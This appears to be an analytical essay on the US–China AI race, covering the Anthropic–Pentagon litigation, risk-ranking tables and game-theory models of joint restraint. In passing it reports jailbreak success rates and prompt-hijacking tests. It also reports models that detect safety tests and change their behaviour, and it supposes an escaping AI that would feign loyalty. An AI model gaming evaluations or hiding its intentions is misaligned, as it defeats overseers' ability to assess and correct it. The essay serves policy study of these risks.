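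On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access within hours.

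Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The ruling concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Once Claude was in place, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it, change it, or shut it down. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official whose memo justified it emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s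 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The law in that case, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' answer to the point that Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use: the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views.

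The two courts reached different results, but the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagreed with her mainly about motive, seeing a failed negotiation where she saw retaliation for speech. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law required deliberate subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

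The government had a serious argument. An elected president commands the armed forces, and few people would want a company's executives to decide during a war which operations may go ahead. The Pentagon's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In May the government's lawyer told the Washington court that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

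*AI-Enabled Coups* gives some support to both sides. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could secretly build its own preferences into a model, which is a milder version of a hidden loyalty. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and buying from a more agreeable company would not remove the risk of hidden preferences. A military whose AI would follow any order from the top would also face the paper's other danger, that a leader would no longer need willing soldiers.

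The case is better evidence for American checks on government than a defender might fear. Anthropic sued on March 9 and had a court order against the government by March 26. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Amodei kept his job and continued to publish. Nothing comparable happened in a Chinese court after Beijing moved against Jack Ma.

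The case also shows the limits of these checks. The government announced its punishment in one afternoon, but final judgment in California took six months, and by then more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. A week after that judgment, a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was not necessarily defying Lin, because the other designation was still in force.

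Judges may also be most reluctant to intervene when the stakes are highest. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A president close to a decisive advantage could probably make the same argument, with more at stake.

Above all, neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because both cases were about how the Pentagon treated a supplier. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A refusal like Xu's or Anthropic's therefore protects people only if whoever is asked next also refuses.

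Even Anthropic's limit on surveillance applied only to Americans, and neither side in the dispute was arguing about spying on people in places like Lagos or Jakarta. The military's terms already allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

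### Is conduct abroad a better test?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that defenders of a democratic lead should ask whether a country is aggressive rather than whether it is authoritarian. Authoritarianism concerns how a government treats its own people, while outsiders need to know whether a country threatens people beyond its borders. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI, so the essay asks why Americans should feel threatened by it.

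The essay finds the United States far more dangerous than China when judged by aggression. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the capture of Maduro and Trump's threat to seize Greenland, and says China has done nothing comparable. It concludes that China is the more trustworthy power abroad, and that the United States should work with China on rules for AI instead of racing it.

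The first step of the argument is sound, and the examples of Albania and Victorian Britain in the previous section support it. The historical comparison also has some merit, since China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. But American power has constrained China throughout, while the United States has been able to fight almost anywhere since 1991. Their records are therefore much better evidence of what America does with great power than of what China would do with it. They justify alarm about American dominance but don't show that Chinese dominance would be gentler.

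A fair test of conduct abroad would also include the good a country does. The US government estimates that the AIDS program President George W. Bush started in 2003 has saved about 25 million lives. The essay mentions nothing like this, and it also leaves out China's threats to Taiwan.

The main reply to the essay is that authoritarianism has stayed mostly internal because it needs so many people. To police what Brazilians say about Xinjiang, Beijing would need thousands of people who read Portuguese, agents in Brazilian cities, and a way to force Brazil's government to cooperate. AI that reads every language could do most of the watching, and a decisive advantage could secure the cooperation. Repression at home would then be better evidence than it has been of how the party might treat people abroad.

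This is a good reply about critics of the party, because Beijing already tries to silence them abroad. It is weaker about the many people who never mention China, since greater ability does not give the party a reason to bother with them. The reply also applies to the United States. About 170,000 American troops could not fully control Iraq at the height of the occupation, and some 4,500 Americans died in the war. AI could remove those limits, so a country that is quick to use force would become more dangerous.

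Domestic institutions can still matter to foreigners, because they affect whether anyone can stop a government from doing harm abroad. American voters and legislators eventually turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, though only after terrible harm to the people living there. A Chinese citizen who opposed a foreign war could not vote against it. This advantage depends on a free press and fair elections surviving in the United States, so the decline V-Dem measured should worry foreigners as well as Americans.

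### Who "we" are

Defenders of the comparative-risk reply often use "the West", "democracies" and "the United States" interchangeably, and they rarely mention the administration in office. Each term requires different evidence, and the choice of term makes the argument stronger or weaker.

If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, Trump will control any American advantage, since his term ends in January 2029. The comparison is then mainly between Trump and Xi, and between the people who can restrain each of them. More people can restrain Trump, as Georgia's secretary of state and Judge Lin showed, and he must leave office on a set date. But his threats against Greenland and his punishment of Anthropic become some of the most relevant evidence. In the LessWrong debate, a commenter from outside the United States favored America on balance but saw little hope for the rest of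 the world under either leader. The commenter thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump.

If AI does not become decisive until the late 2030s, nobody knows who will be president then, so "the United States" is the better term. The country's whole record since 1945 becomes relevant, including the rebuilding of Japan and the invasion of Iraq. On that record, the argument is stronger for an American ally than for a country that Washington has reason to dislike. The trend in American democracy also matters more, because another ten years like the last would leave a different kind of state holding the advantage.

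Democracies as a group have a better recent record than the United States alone. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, reports that over 20 years the American score on Freedom House's scale fell by 12 points, while the average for European Union members fell by 4. V-Dem finds that democracy is improving in Brazil and Poland. "The West" is a less helpful term than "democracies" because it usually leaves out Japan, South Korea and Brazil and brings in the history of the European empires, which is many people's main experience of Western rule. Democracy Without Borders also reports that two Western countries, Britain and Italy, are among the ten where V-Dem newly found democracy in decline in 2025.

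A decisive advantage would be much safer with a coalition of democracies than with one president, provided the coalition's members could refuse to go along with him. At present some of them could. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has influence over who can build AI. But the leading models belong to American companies, and once the United States had enough chips and factories of its own, it would need the Dutch much less. Denmark, which is responsible for Greenland's defense, is a democracy and an American ally, but Trump threatened it anyway. Anyone who promises a democratic lead should therefore be able to explain how Denmark could say no to Washington once the lead was decisive.

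## Ranking the outcomes: dictatorship, loss of control and the long-run future

An AI that had stopped obeying the US government would not obey Denmark's either. Loss of control might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their future. It would hardly matter whether it started in the United States or China.

If a ranking leaves out loss of control to AI, anything that makes Chinese dominance less likely looks like progress, even if it also makes human rule of any kind less likely. Leaving it out also blurs two different reasons for preferring an American lead. In the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* ("x risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), one commenter recalls the same people sometimes saying that a Chinese lead would make an AI takeover more likely, and at other times that the CCP would create a worse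 future even if it kept control. Another commenter guesses that the first reason accounts for two-fifths of how bad a Chinese win would be, and the second for the rest. The two reasons need separate evidence, because the first is about engineering and haste and the second is about how rulers behave.

### How the chance of dictatorship depends on control

A dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys. The chance of a permanent dictatorship is therefore the product of two other chances:

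P(permanent dictatorship) = P(dictatorship | control kept) × P(control kept)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that someone becomes a permanent dictator if people keep control of AI, and the second is the chance that people keep control.

Suppose Nadia and Paul both put the first factor at 40%, mostly because of the CCP. Nadia thinks AI will be fairly easy to control and puts the second factor at 95%, while Paul puts it at 30%. Their government proposes a crash program to beat China. They agree that it would halve the first factor, to 20%, and that rushing would raise the chance of losing control by a fifth.

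| | Nadia, no program | Nadia, program | Paul, no program | Paul, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5% | 6% | 70% | 84% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 38% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| Neither | 57% | 75% | 18% | 13% |

If both disasters are equally bad, Nadia should support the program and Paul should oppose it, although they agree about the CCP. Paul's 12% chance of dictatorship is lower than Nadia's only because he thinks there will probably be no human ruler. More evidence about Xinjiang would change his mind only if it raised his first factor above about 64%. Evidence about whether engineers can control AI would probably do more to reduce their disagreement.

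The second factor may also depend on who leads. If American developers were much better at keeping control of AI, Paul would have his own reason to want them ahead.

### What safety tests show about American and Chinese developers

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that Chinese labs take less care. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

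The jailbreak figures come from September 2025, when the US government's testing center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The government was hardly neutral, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary saying the report made it clear "that American AI dominates", but only a great deal of bias could produce an 86-point gap.

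Newer tests give a more mixed picture. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most malicious requests about hacking, even under public jailbreaks. It also resisted every public hijacking attack, in which instructions planted in an email or document are meant to turn the model against its user. However, when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but far more often than American ones.

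Other Chinese models remain easy to misuse. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3, it helped with offensive hacking "without pushback", according to Forkast.

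These comparisons favor American companies partly because of how they sell their models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do, since anyone can download the Chinese model and even strip out its refusals, but a less fair test of how carefully Z.ai trained it. Z.ai has also become more cautious. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let people run and alter a model, because of the risk of cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it could not control how people modified the model after release. The same article describes a drawback of strict refusals. After a breach involving OpenAI's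 models, the AI platform Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the leading American models declined to help.

Despite the figure of 3 in 13, the other ten labs may have done some testing. CAICT, a research body under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but it published most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Outsiders can't easily hold a company to account for anonymous results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy everywhere.

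The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies more broadly. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. (Max Tegmark, who opposes the entente strategy, co-founded the institute.) Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F, as did the American company xAI, owned by Elon Musk. No company did better than a D+ in "existential safety", the category closest to loss of control, and Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies failed it. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that China's rules on reporting incidents and labeling AI content hold its companies to a higher minimum standard in some respects. So the best American developers are clearly ahead, but the grades do not support a claim about American developers in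 general.

### Misuse is a different danger

Most of these tests measure whether a criminal can get help from a model. Loss of control depends on whether a model obeys the people who run it, and a model that helps anybody with anything may be dangerous because it is so obedient. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks AI risks, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to a headline in its *AI Safety in China*.

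Some more direct evidence favors American developers. *10 key insights*, a post about a project that monitors the risks of leading models, reports that the GPT and Claude families scored consistently low on every risk it tracked, including loss of control. Across all developers, however, the highest loss-of-control score rose by 50% in a year. Low scores are also less reassuring if models can detect when they are being tested. The Singapore lab Neo Research found that several Chinese models could do this and changed their behavior in response, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

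None of these scores reflects who will reach the dangerous stage first. American companies may be more careful with each model and still be more likely to lose control, because they are building the most capable ones. DeepSeek has been trying to catch up with less computing power, so its current safeguards are weak evidence of how careful it would be if it were ahead.

### Would a jealous party keep better control?

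The argument on China's side starts from one of the party's worst qualities, its fear of losing power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He recalled a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of cybersecurity, said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing where the brakes are. Shih thinks the party is afraid that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take away its power. He expects it to put people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI to stop the system if necessary. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has such people, because every major Chinese internet company does.

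This suggests that a party that tolerates no rival church, labor union or billionaire would not tolerate a rival intelligence either. The more someone believes that the CCP cares only about its own power, the more they should expect it to shut down an AI it could not control. A commenter under Tomás B.'s post made a similar argument, that autocrats may restrict superintelligence more than democracies would because they fear any kind of opposition.

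Official concern in China seems to be growing. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found increasing worry about loss of control in a new roadmap for AI standards. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the same danger.

But the party might not recognize the danger. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI down, Shih gave the example of one that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could delete it. An AI trying to escape human control would have good reason to avoid such material and appear loyal, so officials trained to spot dissent might be especially slow to suspect it.

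They would also need someone to tell them the truth. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who noticed a model deceiving its testers might remember what happened to him and stay silent. Erich Grunewald argued that because of this sort of secrecy, the world would hear less about near-disasters in a Chinese project.

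The party also wants AI's capabilities. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for a Washington think tank, observes that Beijing is eager to spread advanced AI even though it tolerates no independent centers of power. He attributes this to the strength of its system of control. That confidence could be dangerous, because a party that believes it has AI under control will give it more to do. Another commenter in Tomás B.'s debate argued similarly that Beijing would build superintelligence if it thought this would keep it in power, and said that the Soviet Union had taken great risks with biological weapons. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, fewer people would also be left to intervene.

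The US government can also stop an AI product quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security, so the case doesn't show that Washington would recognize an AI slipping out of control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, the officials who know how to test models are often not the ones with the authority to stop them.

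### How much safer would an American lead be?

The evidence suggests that the best American developers are somewhat less likely to lose control of a given system, and that the Chinese government might be more willing to stop one if it understood the danger. Even if American leadership is safer overall, it matters by how much. A commenter in Tomás B.'s debate imagined a 15% chance of disaster under American leadership and 22% under Chinese leadership, and warned against treating this gap as a reason for everyone to help America win at full speed.

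The arithmetic supports the warning. If a program raised the chance that America leads from 80% to 90%, the overall risk would fall by 0.7 points, from 16.4% to 15.7%. But if the extra haste added even one point to the risk under each leader, the program would make disaster more likely.

As another commenter wrote, the choice is often between a world in which China trails America by 6 to 12 months and one in which it trails by 3 to 6. It is rarely between American AI and Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a lead is that this interval gives the leader time to stop and check its work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a small extra effort, spending about 5% more than short-term profit would justify, might be enough to give humanity a roughly even chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

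The interval helps only if the leader uses it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Amodei's September proposal goes further, since companies in democracies would begin to slow down before China agreed to anything.

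America is ahead now, so if China takes the lead, it will probably be by a narrow margin, with both sides rushing. This also complicates the comparison between the two leaders, because a close race makes loss of control more likely, whoever is in front. But Beijing might have merged its developers into one project by then, which would at least stop them from racing each other.

### The long-run case against CCP rule

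Longtermists give great weight to the people who might live in the far future, who could number in the trillions or more. A longtermist can accept that a future led by the CCP might go well in many ways and still want America to lead. A party that nobody could overthrow might relax some of its repression. AI might let it plan an economy well, without repeating the famine under Mao. Life for the average person might stay comfortable for thousands of years.

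The longtermist may concede that the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would affect only a tiny share of all the people who will ever live. This reasoning is chilling, because if the party erased a people, they would have no later generations to count as victims. Anyone who thinks that destroying a culture is wrong in itself will reject the concession.

The case against the CCP then rests on the moral progress its rule would prevent. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about slaves, women and animals, usually because someone was free to say the accepted view was wrong. The best possible future may depend on moral ideas that seem as odd today as animal rights would have seemed to a Roman senator. Some may concern digital minds (AI systems that can feel), if they are possible. A party that decides what people may say would probably miss many of these ideas. If civilization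 spreads to other stars, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous.

The argument is more convincing about the party than about China. Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BC, taught that people should care about everyone impartially, long before most Western thinkers did. Taiwan shares much of its culture with the mainland, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. Generalizations about national character did not hold up well in Tomás B.'s debate. One commenter said that China had almost no concept of animal welfare. Another cited Buddhism and claimed that 14% of Chinese people were vegetarian. The first then found a figure of 5%.

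A better objection, from a commenter called Ben, is that Americans tend to think their values are right for everyone, so an AI built on those values might try to reform the whole world. An AI built on Chinese traditions might be content to let foreigners live in ways it considers inferior. If so, an American leader would be more likely to impose a single system on everybody. The CCP's record of limited aims abroad gives this some support, though its treatment of Tibet shows that it is less tolerant of different ways of life inside its borders.

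One commenter expected the CCP to distribute AI's wealth more fairly than the US would, arguing that American growth has mostly enriched the very rich. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi's campaigns against inequality and corruption count in his favor, but that repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong makes it hard to trust him with the future of civilization.

The biggest weakness in the longtermist case is its assumption that America will remain an open society. An open society makes moral discoveries because nobody can silence the people who make them. If a president or a company gained permanent power through superintelligence, America might lose the openness that made it the better choice.

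### How the ranking depends on values

Nadia and Paul treated dictatorship and loss of control as equally bad. Most people would consider one worse, and which one depends on their values. Suppose a free future scores 100, human extinction scores 0, and a permanent dictatorship scores somewhere in between.

The score matters most to people whose estimates of the danger are moderate. Carla agrees with Nadia and Paul about the first factor and about what the crash program would do, but she puts the chance of keeping control at 60%, which the program would lower to 52%. The table shows her average result under four sets of values, using made-up scores for dictatorship.

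| What matters most | Score for permanent dictatorship | Average without the program | Average with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Rights and self-government | 20 | 41 | 44 |
| Diversity of societies | 30 | 43 | 45 |
| The far future | 5 | 37 | 42 |

If Carla cares only about welfare, a dictatorship that keeps people healthy and comfortable is much better than extinction, so she should oppose the program. She should also worry less about who leads, as long as the leader is competent and not cruel. She would rank a ruler who caused terrible suffering much lower.

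If she cares most about rights, she will think that comfort cannot make up for having no voice, so she should support the program. But she should object just as strongly to a permanent American dictator. She might also object to a democratic America that ruled other countries without their consent.

Valuing diversity is a reason to support the program only if an American lead leaves room for other ways of life. Suppose that lead spread one culture across the world, and Carla scored that future at 70 instead of 100. Her average with the program would fall from 45 to 32, and she should oppose the program. A world with several powers could rank above a victory for either side, even if some of those powers governed badly.

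A permanent dictatorship loses nearly as much of the far future's value as extinction does if most of that value depends on moral discoveries that the dictatorship would prevent. Longtermists often treat extinction as by far the worst outcome, and it is much worse than a dictatorship if most of the value lies in having people around to enjoy the future. A longtermist who thought that even the most closed society would reform eventually might score a dictatorship at 60, and would then oppose the program.

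Nadia's and Paul's conclusions depend much less on their values. Nadia would support the program unless she scored dictatorship above about 95, almost as good as freedom. Paul would oppose it unless he scored dictatorship below about -59, far worse than extinction. Some people hold a view like that. In the thread about existential risk, one commenter called futures of vast suffering massively worse than extinction, and suggested that many who prefer an American win are partly afraid of being enslaved by the CCP. The commenter added that supreme power for the American government would not be good either.

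### Lock-in and the chance to recover

Dictatorships have usually ended in one of a few ways. Some ended because the dictator died, as in Spain, which held free elections less than two years after General Franco's death in 1975. In Portugal, army officers overthrew the regime in 1974. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union collapsed after its economy fell far behind its rivals'.

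AI could make each of these endings less likely. A ruler could leave instructions with AI systems that do not age and can copy themselves exactly, so his death might change little. Robot soldiers would not join a coup. A decisive advantage would leave no foreign army strong enough to invade, and AI planners might keep the economy going. If all of this worked, the regime would be locked in.

Nobody knows whether it would work. The AI systems might gradually change, or the ruler's heirs might fight over control of them. But even a regime that lasted only a thousand years would be a catastrophe for the 40 or so generations that lived under it.

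If a government could become locked in, the chance to replace it can matter more over a long enough period than how good it is today. Suppose one government scores 30 out of 100 each year, falls after 50 years, and is replaced by one that scores 90. Another scores 60 every year and never changes. At first, people are better off under the second. After 100 years the totals are equal, and the first path's lead then grows by 30 points a year.

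Recovery is valuable only if what comes next tends to be better, which is not guaranteed. Iranians overthrew the shah in 1979 and got another repressive government. Some things, such as the ban on slavery, are also worth making as permanent as possible. Still, people who can change their government can try again after a bad choice.

By this standard, extinction is the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to recover. A permanent dictatorship comes next, whichever country it started in. A Chinese lead that other countries could still overtake in 2050 might be less bad than an American lead that nobody could ever challenge, even though America is much freer than China today. The standard also favors a democracy that keeps holding real elections, because they give it a way to recover that the CCP does not offer. But if AI ever gave an American president the power to stay in office for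 good, the fact that he had once won an election would matter little to someone born in 2060.

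## Adding joint restraint and other options to the comparison

Nadia, Paul and Carla had to choose between a crash program and no program, with no way to ask China to stop too. If both countries held back, the chances of extinction and of a permanent dictatorship might both fall, so anyone who ranks those two outcomes last has good reason to look for a way to achieve joint restraint. Max Tegmark described one in October 2024, within days of Amodei's proposal for an entente.

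### A race that nobody can win

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose as soon as either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark starts with the safety rules that each country already applies to its own industries, rather than with a treaty. Regulators expect a company to prove that its jet engine has less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and Tegmark would treat AI the same way. Tool AI, his term for systems that people can control and use for specific goals, would pass. He thinks it could provide nearly everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer cars. AGI would fail until somebody showed how to control it. Because AGI could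 be dangerous before it went on sale, the rules would cover development too.

On this view, each government would ban uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, because neither the CCP nor Washington wants to lose power to a machine. Once both had banned it at home, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to do the same.

Readers soon found places where the plan needs trust, though it seems to need none. Several pointed out that the race is suicidal only if losing control is close to certain. A government that expects to keep control may accept some risk to avoid a rival's takeover. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds superintelligence.

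Tegmark answers that nobody has published a plan for controlling AGI that quantifies the risk. He argues that a company with a good plan would want to share it, since losing the race to a controlled AGI is better than losing to an uncontrolled one. This is a good reason to refuse a company permission to build AGI, but it does not show that control will almost certainly fail, and a government afraid of China may not wait for proof.

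Other readers objected that Tegmark had assumed the difficult part by defining tool AI as controllable. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, clearly counts as a tool, but a general assistant might not, because a user could ask it to help build something more dangerous. Tegmark replied that sensible rules would ban unrestricted assistants and allow limited ones. That distinction is harder to make now that companies sell general systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

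A government could also impose strict rules on its companies while its army built AGI in secret. Self-interest would prevent this only if the generals believed in the danger too. When a reader asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support the entente, he didn't name anything. He said that each country would hold back for its own sake once its leaders understood the stakes, and he blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign for their failure to understand so far. But the reader was asking about leaders who hear the warnings and still want to race, and self-interest is not enough to restrain them.

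### How bad losing control has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a stag hunt, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Grace's game, described earlier, changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the chance of disaster rose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) keeps that chance fixed and changes how bad the disaster would be.

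Their model has two countries, each of which can race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. Pausing slows a country down, so if one of two equal rivals races and the other pauses, the one that races wins about 82% of the time. Suppose winning safely scores 100 and losing to a rival who keeps control scores 0. The tables show each country's average score, calculated from the model's formulas, with the American score first.

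If loss of control scores -100:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **US races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

If loss of control scores -500:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 50, 50 | -43, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, -43 | -33, -33 |

At -100 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for the United States whether China pauses (57 against 50) or races (28 against 6). China reasons the same way, so both race and get 28, when both would have got 50 by pausing. At -500 the game is a stag hunt. The United States does better to pause if China pauses (50 against 8) and to race if China races (-33 against -43).

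Once loss of control scores about -159 or lower, each country would hold back as long as the other did. At -159, the fall from winning to losing control is 2.6 times as large as the fall from winning to losing to the rival. Once it is about ten times as large, each country should pause even if the other races. A greater chance of losing control has a similar effect. If racing carried a 50% risk of losing control, each country would hold back as long as the other did, even if it thought losing control was no worse than losing to the rival.

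Carla's scores from the previous section show how much this depends on values. Suppose that a Chinese victory means permanent dictatorship and loss of control means extinction. If Carla cares most about welfare, she scores dictatorship at 80, which makes the drop from a free future to extinction five times as large as the drop to dictatorship. For a government with her values, the race is a stag hunt. If she cares most about rights, she scores dictatorship at 20, and the drop to extinction is only 1.25 times as large. A government with those values is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about China's intentions would not persuade it to pause. It would need an agreement that made cheating fail.

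In a stag hunt, each government also needs enough confidence that its rival will pause before it should pause itself. The threshold is 79% if loss of control scores -200, and 20% if it scores -500. Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs in their own example, which lower it to 11%. They conclude that cooperation could make sense even if inspections were far from perfect. That is true for governments that greatly fear losing control, but much less so for those that fear it only a little more than defeat.

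In the model, a pause is less attractive to a country that is behind, because it is likely to stay behind. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the follower will agree to a mutual pause only if it scores loss of control at about -356 or lower, compared with -159 for equal rivals. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until America is clearly winning before offering a deal. But he and Amodei would also offer China a share of the benefits, which makes a pause easier to accept. If the loser got 30 points instead of 0, the follower would agree at about -219 or lower.

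Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, but their other numbers are illustrative. Two of the team's seven members work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The team also assumes that both governments fear losing control equally. If Beijing scored loss of control at -100 and Washington scored it at -500, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, so Washington would race too. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

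### What follows if the lead would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman derive a stag hunt from the premises of those who advocate racing. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It then describes three dangers the winner would have to survive.

1. **War.** If China believed that an American project would leave it defenseless, it would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. Washington could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. A project this large would be very hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then an American victory would be far from assured.
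2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner. And a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is when control is likely to be hardest.
3. **Tyranny at home.** Whoever controlled the system could use it for a coup like those described earlier.

If these dangers are serious enough, even a country that could race alone would prefer that nobody raced. The argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage, because a more decisive advantage would give China more reason to attack. It is weaker against people who want a year's lead in ordinary AI.

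The threat of tyranny may also fail to deter the people who make the decision. A president or party leader who expected to control superintelligence might count the extra power as a benefit. That power would frighten everyone else in his government, but they might not learn of the project in time.

### What to limit, and who is bound

The most detailed design for joint restraint is a 15-article treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a milder arrangement, in a scenario where the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.

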